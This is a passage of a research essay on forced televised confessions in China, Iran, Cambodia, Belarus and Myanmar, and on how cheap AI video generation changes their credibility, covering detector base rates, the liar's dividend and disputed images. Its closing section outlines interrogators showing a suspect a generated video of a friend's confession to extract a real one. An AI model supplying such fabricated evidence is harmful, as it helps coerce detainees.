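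The first of the videos, in February 2019, showed the musician Abdurehim Heyit, whom foreign media had reported dead in custody. His head was shaved and he had stubble. He sat in front of grey tiles and said he was in good health. According to The Diplomat's *A ‘Proof of Death’ Video From Xinjiang*, his appearance and awkward speech alarmed activists, many of whom thought he was speaking under duress. Uyghurs abroad then launched the hashtag #MeTooUyghur to demand news of their own relatives.

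*The Government Never Oppresses Us* (Upson, 2021), written for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, analyses 22 videos from state media and draws on interviews with five activists. Upson left out people whose identity was uncertain or who were unknown abroad, as well as 13 videos whose link to state media was unclear.

Most of the people in the videos are relatives of activists abroad. They often address the activist directly, but the videos are also aimed at foreign viewers, since their publishers include English-language outlets such as CGTN and *Global Times*. The speakers describe their jobs, pensions and hobbies and thank the state, and many ask the activist to stop campaigning. One young man, Rozi Memet Atawulla, looks away from the camera and lists his working hours, his salary, basketball and dinners with his girlfriend, then adds, "Yesterday we got married." His brother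 abroad told Upson that Rozi had earned more selling fruit and cooked meals before his official "skills training". Families sit among carpets and wall hangings of a kind the authorities had been telling Uyghur households to remove.

The videos have mixed effects on relatives. Upson describes them as intimidation, since they remind activists who is holding their families. But they also give activists news of those families. Aziz Sulayman, one of the activists whom Upson interviewed, had never received a video and kept campaigning partly in the hope that he would. The poet Aziz Isa Elkun, who lives in exile, had not seen or spoken to his elderly mother for three years when a CGTN crew travelled to her village and filmed her denouncing him. The film was also evidence that she was alive. By answering campaigns with videos, the authorities gave other families a reason to start their own campaigns.

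### The death of Mihriay Erkin

Mihriay Erkin, a young Uyghur scientist, left Japan for Xinjiang in June 2019 under pressure from her parents, and the authorities detained her. Two years later, a Radio Free Asia reporter telephoned the police in her home town and confirmed her death. After the *New York Times* wrote about her in July 2021, the Xinjiang government's news department privately sent the reporter a video. In it, a woman who says she was Erkin's doctor lists conditions including hepatitis B, severe anaemia and malnutrition, and says that Erkin refused food and treatment, pulled out her drips and died of organ failure. Erkin's younger brother, Mirshat, supports this account.

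Two of the 22 videos that Upson had already collected concerned men who had died, although The Diplomat presented this "proof of death" as new. The private delivery was more unusual. Erkin's uncle, the activist Abduweli Ayup, thought the officials wanted a retraction from the newspaper. He argued that if the medical details were true, they showed what detention had done to a healthy 30-year-old woman. He also noticed how closely the brother's words matched the doctor's, and imagined how many times Mirshat must have practised them.

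Ayup rejected the official story but did not doubt that the young man on screen was his nephew. Relatives commonly respond to proof-of-life videos this way. They disregard the speech about pensions and happiness and study the face, because all they can learn from the video is that the person was alive during filming. Viewers who suspect that software generated the face cannot learn even this much, though the footage may be real. Such suspicion weakens a confession less, because a confession can frighten people who know that the police wrote every word. As convincing fakes become easier to make, a government that wants to prove a prisoner is alive will need something harder to imitate, such as an unscripted call in which the family asks the questions.

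### The evidence up to 2026

Chinese authorities have continued to coerce detainees. *Swept Under the Rug* (2026), a report by the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, examined more than 200 cases of alleged torture in custody between 2016 and 2025. In 15% of them, prisoners of conscience said that officials had tortured them to force a confession. The report's summary calls forcing a confession the typical purpose of torture, which is a stronger claim than the 15% figure supports. The figure also covers the whole decade, so it cannot show whether forced confessions became rarer once realistic video generators were available. It includes confessions that were never televised.

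The evidence about broadcasting is older. The latest broadcast that Ofcom punished as a confession dates from November 2019, and the Erkin video dates from 2021. In September 2026 Safeguard Defenders published interviews with eight former CGTN employees. Radio Free Asia's *“保护卫士”报告披露CGTN内部新闻审查* (2026) summarised them as an account of how the channel chooses and censors its news. The interviews suggest that the party still controls CGTN closely, but they do not establish how many confessions the channel now airs.

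None of the cases described here has been shown to involve synthetic media. Humphrey, Dahlin, Lam and Wang all said they had sat in front of a camera, and they complained of threats, scripts and editing. Nearly all of this footage predates generators that could have produced a convincing substitute, so it does not show whether Chinese agencies have since made a synthetic confession or proof-of-life video.

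## Iran and Cambodia: filmed confessions when fakes are cheap

Iran's largest wave of televised confessions came after realistic video generators became available, whereas most of the known Chinese footage is older. The wave began with the protests of 28 December 2025. By then Google's Veo 3, which generates video with synchronised speech, had been on the market for seven months, and anyone could download free models that animate a photograph to match a soundtrack.

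The protests started over economic grievances and grew into a mass movement against the Islamic Republic. On 8 January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet, and security forces killed thousands of people in the crackdown. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, officials increasingly prosecuted dissent as collaboration with the enemy. State media broadcast detainees' confessions before and during the war, and officials presented them as proof that foreign powers had organised the unrest.

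Iran has filmed confessions since the first years after the 1979 revolution. According to the Associated Press, Mehdi Bazargan, the first prime minister after the revolution, warned that he might himself end up on television "repeating things like a parrot".

### Counting the broadcasts

Nobody has counted Iran's broadcast confessions consistently from year to year. Two activist groups, Justice for Iran and the International Federation for Human Rights, found around 350 on state media from 2010 to 2020. In 2022, the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested over her hijab, set off nationwide protests. Iran Human Rights and Together Against the Death Penalty counted at least 37 televised confessions in the following weeks, but included only those by people who faced execution. Together Against the Death Penalty put the total for 2025 at 40 to 60.

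The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group, had counted at least 97 of the latest broadcasts after about two weeks of protests. Its count had reached 240 by 26 January, according to *Iran broadcasting forced 'confessions' to deter dissent*, an AFP report by Williams (2026). Human Rights Watch separately reviewed 139 clips that state and state-affiliated media had aired by 6 February.

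| Period | Count | Unit | Rough weekly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | About 350 | Forced confessions on state media | 0.6–0.7 | Associated Press |
| Weeks after the 2022 protests began | At least 37 | Confessions by people facing execution | 3–5, assuming 8 to 12 weeks | Associated Press |
| 2025 | 40–60 | Confessions aired | About 1 | Associated Press |
| About two weeks from 28 December 2025 | At least 97 | Protesters' confessions | About 48 | Associated Press |
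| 28 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 | At least 240 | Protesters' confessions | About 58 | Williams |
| 28 December 2025 to 6 February 2026 | 139 | Clips that researchers reviewed | 24 | Human Rights Watch |

These rates are only roughly comparable. The 2022 figure leaves out everyone who did not face execution, and the period it covers has no stated end. The last row counts only the clips Human Rights Watch examined, so it is not evidence of a slowdown, and the organisation itself says state media aired hundreds. Clip counts also differ from confession counts because one clip can show several people. A group that watches television every day during a crisis will probably catch short items that a study looking back over ten years would miss.

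Such differences cannot explain all of the increase. Even if the study of 2010–2020 missed nine out of every ten confessions, the true rate would have been six or seven a week, and the rate in early January 2026 would still have been about seven times higher.

Mass arrests explain much more, because broadcast confessions grew roughly in step with arrests. At the earlier date, HRANA had counted 97 confessions and 18,100 arrests, or 5.4 confessions per thousand arrests. By the later one, it had counted 240 confessions and more than 41,000 arrests, or 5.9 per thousand. No good comparison exists from earlier years. The authorities detained over 22,000 people in 2022, which gives 1.7 confessions per thousand, but that again counts only prisoners who faced execution. It is therefore unclear whether the authorities became more inclined to film each prisoner or just had far more prisoners to film.

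Either way, the series is evidence against fakes replacing forced confessions on a large scale, since arrests and forced recordings both rose steeply. There could still be a small effect, because nobody knows how many prisoners the authorities would have filmed in the same crisis without generative AI. The counts also cover only broadcast confessions. Interrogators may have recorded many more for the courts or their own files.

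### What the 2026 videos look like

In a typical video, a handcuffed detainee with a blurred face speaks over dramatic music. Editors cut in grainy security footage of people who appear to start fires or attack officers, and some videos show crude homemade weapons. An unseen interrogator often questions the detainee. In one clip that Williams describes, the interrogator presses a man about the deaths of security personnel, and the man's voice trembles as he says he made a mistake.

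Other clips are much rougher than the Chinese recordings, which involved scripts and retakes. Human Rights Watch found that officers had filmed some during arrests, on the street, in police stations and in vehicles carrying detainees. Many of the speakers wore blindfolds. In one clip, two men question a visibly terrified young person in handcuffs and accuse him of carrying stones in his bag to throw at security forces. Filming a prisoner on the way to a police station costs almost nothing, so faking these clips with AI would have saved very little money.

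Many of the admissions concern ordinary dissent. Detainees confess to chanting slogans, writing on walls or sending footage to Persian-language media abroad. One man admitted sending pictures of the protests to Donald Trump through social media. Interrogators accused some people only of following opposition accounts.

Children also appear in the confessions. Human Rights Watch identified two 16-year-old girls who said they had received foreign support and instructions, and a 16-year-old boy whom the broadcast introduced as a "leader of riots". Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes how security forces arrested 15-year-old Abbas Nio Bajizahi in north-eastern Iran, dragging him out of bed. He was next seen blindfolded in a blurred confession video.

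The head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, also questioned detainees on television, with the Tehran prosecutor among the officials present. State media said the sessions took place during a five-hour visit to a detention facility. Iranian law limits defendants in national security cases to lawyers approved by the head of the judiciary, at least during the investigation, so Ejei also controlled who could defend the people he questioned.

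The case of Venus Hosseininejad, a young member of the Baha'i religious minority, is unusual because her family could describe how the authorities obtained her statement. They arrested her on 8 January and for 15 days did not tell her parents which agency was holding her. On 1 February state television broadcast confessions by her and two other young adults in a programme that linked them to "Zionist networks" and Satanism. Three days later media outside Iran published a letter from her parents. According to the letter, she told them in one of three short telephone calls that she had agreed to "cooperate" under severe physical and mental pressure because interrogators promised to release her.

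In their letter, her parents dispute the truth of what she said but confirm that she said it. If a confession were fabricated, the prisoner's family could also deny that the prisoner ever said it, provided they could reach the prisoner. If they had only a few short calls, perhaps with an interrogator listening, they might not find out for weeks that the recording was fake.

### From the interrogation room to the gallows

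Confessions have a more direct legal use in Iran than they seem to have had in the Chinese television cases. Iran's penal code lists confession first among the ways to prove a crime. The Center for Human Rights in Iran, another US-based group, told AFP that courts routinely convict on coerced confessions alone, including in capital cases. Iran Human Rights' *Forced Televised Confessions in 2025* (2026) reports that interrogators often threaten defendants into repeating the false account in court.

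Saleh Mohammadi, a 19-year-old wrestling champion, told a court in Qom that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. On 3 February, after proceedings of less than a month, the court sentenced him to death over the killing of a member of the security forces. The authorities executed him on 19 March. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), prepared with the Abdorrahman Boroumand Center, counts 29 executions connected with the recent protests between 18 March and the end of August, 16 of them on charges that did not involve a killing. Mohammad Amini Dehaghani, for example, was executed for offences that included setting fire to a governor's office. The judiciary's news agency said the court had relied on his confessions and on security-camera footage that allegedly showed him taking part.

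Ghazi's *An Iranian Colonel Was Killed In January Protests*, written for the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL in July 2026, reported that 16 people faced charges at a trial in Isfahan over protests in the city during which a Revolutionary Guard colonel had died. Sources in Iran said the authorities had tortured the defendants to extract confessions. bianet's *İran* (2026) reported that one of them, 20-year-old Taraneh Rahimi, confessed after torture and a threat to rape her twin, and that the case file contained no evidence about the two deaths at issue.

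At the end of August, Radio Farda, RFE/RL's Persian-language service, reported ten death sentences in the Shohada Square case. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian regime sentences 10 protesters to death* gives the same number and adds that six others received 25 years. The two reports appear to concern the same case, and if so, these sentences account for all 16 defendants. In November, Radio Farda named the two judges who had conducted the hearings and two other men who had issued the sentences.

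That last detail makes it harder to see the confessions purely as evidence. Judges who sentence people they have never heard presumably would not examine a generated video closely either. But a signed confession gives the court a document to cite, and a defendant who has already given in is less likely to challenge it. Interrogation can also produce names and other leads, which a generated confession cannot.

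According to Iran Human Rights, Iranian state media air confessions after an arrest, when the public protests against a sentence, and just before or after an execution. The group names 13 people executed in 2025 whose confessions state media had broadcast. Amnesty International's *Tortured, disappeared, executed* examined 18 videos showing dozens of confessions from the first three months of the war and found that several of the videos had aired on the day of an execution.

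### Are people staying at home?

Reuters published its investigation in October 2026 after more than 75 interviews, including with human rights experts and lawyers. It describes state media endlessly playing confessions, re-enactments of alleged treason and news of executions. Many Iranians told Reuters that the campaign was working, and that people who might have gone out to protest were "paralysed with fear". In June, RFE/RL's *'Afraid To Talk'* had reported that Iranians said the climate of fear was worse than before the war.

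Fear has not ended all open dissent. On 16 September, the fourth anniversary of Mahsa Amini's death, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their businesses and security forces moved in, according to Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike on Mahsa Amini* (2026). The strike is consistent with the Reuters account because shopkeepers can close their shops without joining a crowd, which may be why they chose this form of protest.

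The interviews show that people are afraid, but not how much of that fear came from the televised confessions and how much from the state's killings. By autumn Iranians had seen security forces shoot protesters in the street and the state carry out public hangings. They had also lived through a war and an 88-day internet shutdown. Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026) reports HRANA's count of 35 executions linked to the January protests and 113 protest detainees facing death sentences. Anyone who knew even part of this had reason to stay at home without seeing a confession.

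Filmed confessions and executions probably depend on each other. A video of an anonymous young man saying he regrets throwing stones is frightening only when viewers know that the state has executed young men for the same thing. A fabricated confession could provoke some of the same fear for as long as the real executions continued, so it would supplement the violence rather than replace it.

### Why blur the face of a real prisoner?

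Once a prisoner's face is blurred beyond recognition, the government does not need AI to fake a confession, because an actor or a police officer could read the lines. Iranian state television could have done this decades ago. If interrogators have kept using real prisoners anyway, the difficulty of making a convincing fake was probably never their main reason for doing so.

One likely reason the authorities still film real confessions is that they would interrogate prisoners anyway. They want a confession for the court and information about other protesters, and once a prisoner has agreed to talk, filming adds little work. Hosseininejad's interrogators offered to release her if she cooperated, and the resulting confession was shown on television. An AI-generated video would have spared her the filming, but she might still have faced the same pressure beforehand.

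A blurred speaker may also be anonymous only to strangers. Relatives may recognise the voice, and people who were at the same protest may recognise the events. In January, a video spread online of a teenager being questioned about a killing, in which an official tells him he will face charges that could lead to his execution. Social media users identified him as 18-year-old Shervin Bagherian. Once viewers know a prisoner's name, they can follow what happens to him. An invented speaker has no family or classmates to spread the news and cannot appear in a list of the executed. Officials could put a real prisoner's name on a generated voice, but they would still need to hold the prisoner.

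In Prague and in many of the Chinese cases, the confessions were meant to discredit people the audience knew, so their faces had to be visible. Most of the Iranian speakers in 2026 were unknown before their arrest. Blurring their faces may make the threat more effective, since the speaker could be anyone who joined a march.

The same blurring makes it impossible to rule out that some of the 240 broadcasts used actors or generated speakers. HRANA bases its judgement that torture often precedes the confessions on testimony from former detainees, not on tests of each video. People have already disputed whether pictures of some Iranian women detainees are authentic. But none of the groups that followed the broadcasts reported finding a synthetic confession, and the cases they could trace involved real people in custody.

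### Cambodia's confessions and what they buy

Cambodia is a useful comparison because its confessions do not come from a sudden uprising with tens of thousands of arrests. The Cambodian People's Party (CPP) has ruled for decades. Hun Sen was prime minister until 2023, when he handed the office to his son, Hun Manet. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed more than 140 videos and news reports of confessions and apologies from the previous decade and interviewed nine activists, relatives and lawyers.

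Most of the people confessing are opposition politicians and activists. The authorities typically charge them with incitement, which carries up to two years in prison, or with plotting against the state, which carries five to ten. Courts almost always refuse bail. One former prisoner described a cell where 90 to 100 inmates shared two toilets and guards or other prisoners regularly beat people. Another reported paying at least $200 a month in bribes for adequate food and sanitary products. Officials then offer prisoners release if they apologise on camera and ask to join the ruling party.

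Fresh News, an outlet close to the government, has published more than 90 such confessions since 2018, about ten or eleven a year. In a 14-minute video from May 2023, ten men in prison uniform stand in a line and take turns expressing regret in similar words. When one hesitates, a voice off camera supplies his next word, and people can be heard laughing at several points. The authorities released the men shortly afterwards.

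Some people who confess receive government posts as well as their freedom. Police arrested an activist who had organised Cambodian migrant workers in South Korea after he criticised Hun Sen on Facebook in March 2023. Within a week he had apologised on video, insisting that no one had forced him, and was out on bail. In April he wrote asking to join the CPP. The day after Fresh News published his letter, the government made him an undersecretary of state at the Labour Ministry, and it promoted him later that year. Another opposition official went from arrest to confession, release and a government post within 72 hours. A 19-year-old social activist, whom police arrested during a crackdown on criticism of a regional development zone, received only bail, and prosecutors kept the charges open.

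Human Rights Watch did not interview the people in the Fresh News examples, because contacting them could have put them at risk. One of them has publicly denied being coerced. The evidence of pressure comes from the nine interviews and from how closely release and promotion followed each confession. A defence lawyer said that all his political clients had been pressured to confess and join the party, and that those who confessed all had to make a video. Some prisoners still refuse, including an opposition activist who has spent more than five years in prison. His child told the researchers that he will not apologise because he did nothing wrong.

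The recordings do lasting damage to those who give in. An activist who confessed said that friends stopped talking to him and even some diplomats and international organisations no longer trusted him. An opposition member admitted not trusting colleagues who came back after confessing. A deepfake might create some of the same suspicion, at least until the person denied it. But it could not make an opponent take a government job or avoid politics for years afterwards, which seems to be much of what the Cambodian government wants.

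Belarus has used filmed repentances in a similar way since the disputed presidential election of August 2020. Security agencies and channels close to them post short videos on Telegram in which detainees give their names, admit to protesting, insulting officials or following banned channels, and apologize. Raman Pratasevich followed his first video with a far longer interview on state television in June 2021. He wept, praised President Alexander Lukashenko and renounced his political work, with marks visible on his wrists. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison in May 2023. Lukashenko pardoned him the same month, and Pratasevich thanked the president on camera.

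Cambodia still holds many critics. Human Rights Now's *Cambodia's government has accelerated its assault on civil and political rights* counts at least 82 people arrested for speech or activism in 2025 and gives a figure of 117 for August 2026, apparently the number then in custody. These figures measure different things, so they do not establish a rise, but they give no sign that the government needs fewer prisoners. A yearly count of the Fresh News confessions would be a better test of whether fakes are replacing coerced confessions than the Iranian series, because no single uprising dominates the period, but the published total is not broken down by year. The total does establish that Cambodian officials were still offering prisoners their freedom in return for filmed confessions several years after software could fake them.

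## When real footage is taken for a fake

Once people know that software can fake a confession, they may also disbelieve a real one. Many viewers in Myanmar seem to have done so in March 2021.

The army had overthrown Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government on 1 February and arrested senior members of her party, the National League for Democracy. One of them was Phyo Min Thein, chief minister of the Yangon region. On 23 March military-run television showed him saying that he had visited Suu Kyi alone three or four times, bringing silk, food, US dollars and gold bars in shopping bags to win support for his work. The army used the accusation in a corruption case against her.

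### Why viewers suspected a deepfake

People who knew Phyo Min Thein were suspicious of the voice. The historian Thant Myint-U, who had met him dozens of times, wrote that it did not sound like him at all, and a journalist who had interviewed him agreed. Other viewers said that his lips did not match the sound and that his movements seemed to repeat. According to the news site KrASIA, some of them ran the video through Deepware, an online detector, which gave a 90% chance that an algorithm had generated it.

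Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, told KrASIA that viewers suspected either a face swap or, more probably, a lip-sync dub, in which software redraws a real person's mouth and lower face to match somebody else's speech. He thought it more likely that Phyo Min Thein had read a forced confession from a teleprompter. Compression could explain the odd lip movements. A bare room makes a voice sound different from a television interview, and so does reading a script under duress. Gregory was less sure about the audio, which he wanted specialists to analyse further, and he accepted that poor picture quality could also hide digital editing. In Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, he said that someone was probably dictating the minister's words but was unlikely to be faking them digitally.

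The circumstances also made a forced statement more likely than a deepfake. The army already held Phyo Min Thein, so it needed only a script and a camera, whereas few people could make a convincing deepfake in 2021. Two years earlier, many Uyghur activists had suspected duress when they watched Abdurehim Heyit's similarly awkward video.

Deepware's 90% was the software's own score, not the chance that the video was fake. That chance also depends on how often the detector wrongly flags real footage of the same quality and on how common deepfakes are among such broadcasts. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of real videos, and ten broadcasts in a thousand are fake. It will flag nine fakes and 99 real broadcasts, so a flagged broadcast has only about an 8% chance of being fake. These figures are hypothetical, and viewers in Myanmar had no way of knowing the true ones.

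A few months later, WITNESS (2021) wrote that the video probably wasn't a deepfake. Amateurs had used the detectors without understanding how they worked, and had no expert to ask about the results. WITNESS called for a standing group of forensic specialists who could examine disputed videos of public importance.

### The same accusation in court

On 1 October 2021 Phyo Min Thein repeated the accusation in person at a court in the capital, Naypyitaw. Suu Kyi's lawyer Khin Maung Zaw said the testimony matched the video, according to Myanmar Now's *Former NLD chief minister testifies against Suu Kyi in corruption case*. Phyo Min Thein kept his head down, did not look at Suu Kyi, and spoke so softly that her lawyers had to ask him to speak up. Eleven Myanmar's *Fmr. Yangon Chief minister Phyo Min Thein yet to be charged* (2021) reported that the army had held him for eight months without charging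 him.

The case that he was forced to read the text in the March footage is strong but circumstantial. The army could evidently get him to say the words in person, so it had little reason to generate a video of him saying them. His testimony does not prove that the footage was genuine, however, because the army could have generated the video and later forced him to repeat its text.

The video was real, but that did not prove the accusation was true. The witness was still the army's prisoner, and he had already spent 1991 to 2005 in jail for his politics. Suu Kyi's lawyers told The Irrawaddy that she dismissed his claims as "all absurd". That October the military barred the lawyers from speaking publicly about the case. In April 2022 the court sentenced her to five years after a closed trial that rested largely on his testimony, according to JURIST's *Myanmar court sentences Aung San Suu Kyi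 to 5 years for corruption* (2022). The accusation reached court even though many people had thought the video was fake and someone had turned it into a clip of the minister bobbing along to a song.

The deepfake theory may also have distracted people from how the army was treating him, because the army would not have needed to threaten him if it had faked his words.

### Eight women whom people took for inventions

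On 20 April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist, posted a collage of eight women on X and wrote that Iran was preparing to hang them. President Donald Trump shared it the next day, hours before US and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and asked Iran's leaders to release the women. A post on X then mocked him for begging Iran to spare "8 AI-generated women".

The pictures did look artificial. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, argues that they were real photographs that someone had probably retouched with AI. The retouching smoothed the women's skin and added stylised black backgrounds, so pictures of eight unconnected people could pass for a single set. Investigators can still trace the person in an enhanced photograph, whereas a generated portrait may show no real person. But both may carry signs of AI, and ordinary photo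 software now adds these to many authentic pictures.

Fact-checkers therefore asked about the women's cases. For *Trump Truth Social Post Does NOT Show '8 AI-Generated Women' Facing Execution*, Payne (2026) obtained a list from Iran Human Rights, which said all eight women were real and that it knew of only one death sentence. For *What do we know about the viral claims of Iranian protesters*, Paternoster (2026) checked the list with Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), the group behind the HRANA news agency. The table combines their findings with details from Alimardani.

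| Woman | Status given by Iran Human Rights, April 2026 | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Bita Hemmati | Sentenced to death | Could still appeal; HRA says prosecutors relied on forced confessions that had been broadcast |
| Mahboubeh Shabani | Facing charges that carry the death penalty | Accused of carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle; HRA could not confirm how serious the charges were |
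| Diana Taherabadi | Arrested and threatened with a death sentence | 15 when security forces took her from her home |
| Ghazal Ghalandari | No news since her arrest in January | Aged 16; HRA had no credible report that she was still in detention |
| Ensieh Nejati | No news since her arrest on 10 January | HRA's sources said she was still in detention |
| Panah Movahedi | Disappeared during a protest on 9 January | Her family had heard nothing |
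| Golnaz Naraghi | Released on bail | An emergency doctor |
| Venus Hosseininejad | Released on bail | Interrogators had forced her to confess on television |

It is less certain that each picture shows the woman named. Snopes could not confirm the source of every image or match every face to a name, and Alimardani regards six of the eight women as verified.

Trump was wrong about most of the women. On 22 April he announced that Iran had called off the executions of eight women planned for that night, and would free four of them and jail the other four for a month. Alimardani found no rights group, court filing or reporter as a source for these numbers. At least two of the women were already out on bail, according to Iran Human Rights.

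The Iranian judiciary's account was also false. Its news agency, Mizan, replied that none of the women had been sentenced to death, that some were free and that the others faced prison at most. Both rights groups contradicted this about Hemmati, and Iran Human Rights also contradicted it about Shabani. But Trump had exaggerated so much that the judiciary could call the whole story fake news and be right about most of the women named. After his second post, Mizan accused him of "fabricating achievements from false news", according to Internazionale's *Trump says eight Iranian women won’t be executed, Iran disputes entire account* (2026).

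Meanwhile, Paternoster found, accounts linked to Iran were spreading the rumour that AI had generated the post. This contradicted both the judiciary's statement that women in the post had been released and state television's broadcast of Hosseininejad's confession less than three months earlier. Iran's embassy in South Africa then posted eight openly AI-generated women in hijab, joked that Iran would execute them the next day, and thanked ChatGPT. The rumour and the joke gave people different reasons to ignore the eight cases.

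### Fakes that Tehran could point to

Some of the material that Iran's opponents circulated really was synthetic. On 23 June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin, a Tehran prison that holds many political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of the prison gates blowing apart, and outlets including the BBC and Sky News shared it. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) concluded that AI had probably produced the clip, partly because it contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a panel of specialists that WITNESS runs, supported that conclusion.

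IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* summarises an investigation into the clip's origin by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. One account on X posted the clip at 11:52 Tehran time, minutes after the bombing began, and a second shared it at 12:05, while the strikes continued. Within 90 minutes, accounts in the same network were urging people to march on the prison and free the inmates, and falsely telling them the area was safe. The timing suggests that whoever prepared the clip knew about the attack in advance. Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli government body or contractor most likely ran the network of more than 50 accounts, but it inferred this from when and how the accounts posted.

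Israel did bomb the prison. The attack killed prisoners, visiting relatives and people who lived nearby. The fake clip made it look like a precise strike on a gate. Someone who learns only that the clip was fake might wrongly doubt that anyone died.

The evidence for AI-made "victims" is much weaker. The IBTimes UK headline describes an Israeli-linked project that fabricates them, but the article's only support is a post on X from April 2026. The post accuses the organisation Generative AI for Good of creating AI portrayals of Iranian victims to build support for regime change. Even if the accusation is accurate, the post does not establish whether the AI-generated faces protected the identities of real witnesses or depicted invented people.

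Alimardani describes a clearer case from early 2026. The opposition broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video supposedly showing guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guard base as human shields. Iran's judiciary correctly called the video fake in a formal statement, then used the fabrication to dismiss evidence about its prisons in general. The broadcaster quietly removed the video.

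Iran's own footage has raised similar doubts. On 15 June 2025, its state media released a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran's Tajrish district. Specialists who examined the video noticed physical inconsistencies, and some of their tools found signs of generative AI. BBC Verify and the forensics professor Hany Farid found no conclusive sign of fakery. Other evidence confirmed the strike and its casualties. WITNESS had wanted expert help for viewers in Myanmar, but the experts who examined the Tehran video could not agree on whether it was real.

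### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Chesney and Citron predicted that convincing fakes would help people deny things they had really done. A person could make a fake that contradicts the accusation, which is risky because somebody may expose it, or could simply call authentic evidence a deepfake. They called this benefit the liar's dividend, and argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because warnings about fakes give people a reason to doubt genuine recordings.

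A video is strong evidence of an event when it is much more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. A viewer might think there is a one-in-five chance that guards beat a prisoner, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the viewer considers a video of the beating 100 times more likely to exist if the beating happened, seeing it raises the odds to 25 to 1, or a 96% chance. If easily made fakes reduce that ratio to 3, seeing the video raises the odds only to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and the guards benefit from the viewer's doubt without having proved anything.

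Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian governments to benefit most when people no longer trust what they see and hear, because power then passes to whoever has the most prominent voice. People also tend to accept information that suits them, and the possibility of a deepfake gives them an excuse to reject the rest.

### Testing the effect with text and video

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether false claims of fakery work. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks. Most read about the remarks, but in two of the experiments a total of 3,467 participants watched a clip of about ten seconds instead.

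In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or one of two invented replies. Both replies called the story false and misleading or, for the clips, called the video a deepfake. One also stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

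The false claims worked against text reports. Across the experiments, the reply about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the reply blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, which political psychologists would call small to medium effects. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either reply. Even voters from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

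The replies mostly failed against video, with no significant gain in support in three of the four comparisons. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers could not say why the result had changed since 2021. The 2022 survey came just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8%.

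Several findings suggest that the liar's dividend is limited. Claiming misinformation earned more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial, so some of the benefit may be what liars have always gained from denial. A fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed almost all of the gain. The claims did not lower trust in the media compared with staying silent. The evidence on belief was mixed. In the one experiment that asked directly whether the politician had made the remarks, 44% of participants who saw no reply believed so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one.

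These results probably understate the problem today, because the last experiment took place before most people could generate a realistic video by typing a sentence. They are harder to apply to authoritarian countries, because the experiments concerned offensive remarks, and people may react differently to evidence of torture. The politicians in the experiments also could not arrest the person who filmed them or close the newspaper that checked their denial.

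### Whom the doubt helps

Confession videos can be less useful to a state when viewers doubt they are real. In Myanmar, such doubt gave Suu Kyi's supporters a reason to reject Phyo Min Thein's accusation without deciding whether he had betrayed her. Some Cambodian activists were shunned after confessing, but former colleagues who think a recording is synthetic have no reason to shun the person in it. Doubt may do less to reduce the fear these videos cause.

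But a government that holds the prisoner can often answer doubts about a video, as Myanmar's did when it put Phyo Min Thein on the witness stand. It can also ignore the doubts, because its courts do not need to convince the public.

In January 2026, contacts in Iran sent Alimardani photographs of blood on the pavements of Shiraz. The photographers had pointed their phones at the ground because they could not risk being seen taking pictures. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had protest images. Images taken this way often lack a named witness or a view of the surroundings, and detectors may wrongly flag them as fake. The people who could confirm what the images show may be in prison or work for the government that denies it.

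In 2021, Gregory advised viewers to be sceptical of the Myanmar confession without concluding that everything was fake. He expected those in power to start using the same doubts to dismiss citizens' videos of abuse and officers' admissions of war crimes. Viewers could reject the minister's confession without calling it a deepfake, because he was a prisoner and his captors controlled the broadcast. Those reasons would not apply to a bystander's film of soldiers shooting at a crowd, but anyone can say "it could be AI" about any recording.

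Iran Human Rights could answer the rumour because its information about the women's arrests, charges and releases did not depend on the collage. Such a record is harder to dismiss than a picture, but researchers need contact with families, lawyers and former prisoners to compile it. When Trump shared the collage, Iran was under a near-total internet blackout.

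## Fabricated evidence shown to a suspect to obtain a real confession

A security service can also use a fake to obtain a real confession. Interrogators might show a detainee a generated video in which a friend confesses and names him as the organiser. If the detainee decides that silence is now pointless and confesses on camera, the recording shown in court or on television is authentic. Forensic tests would find nothing wrong with it, because the generated video was used only in the interrogation.

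Psychologists call this kind of lie a false-evidence ploy, and police used it long before generative AI. Research on ordinary criminal suspects gives some idea of how well it works and what a realistic video might add.

### A false witness and a doctored video

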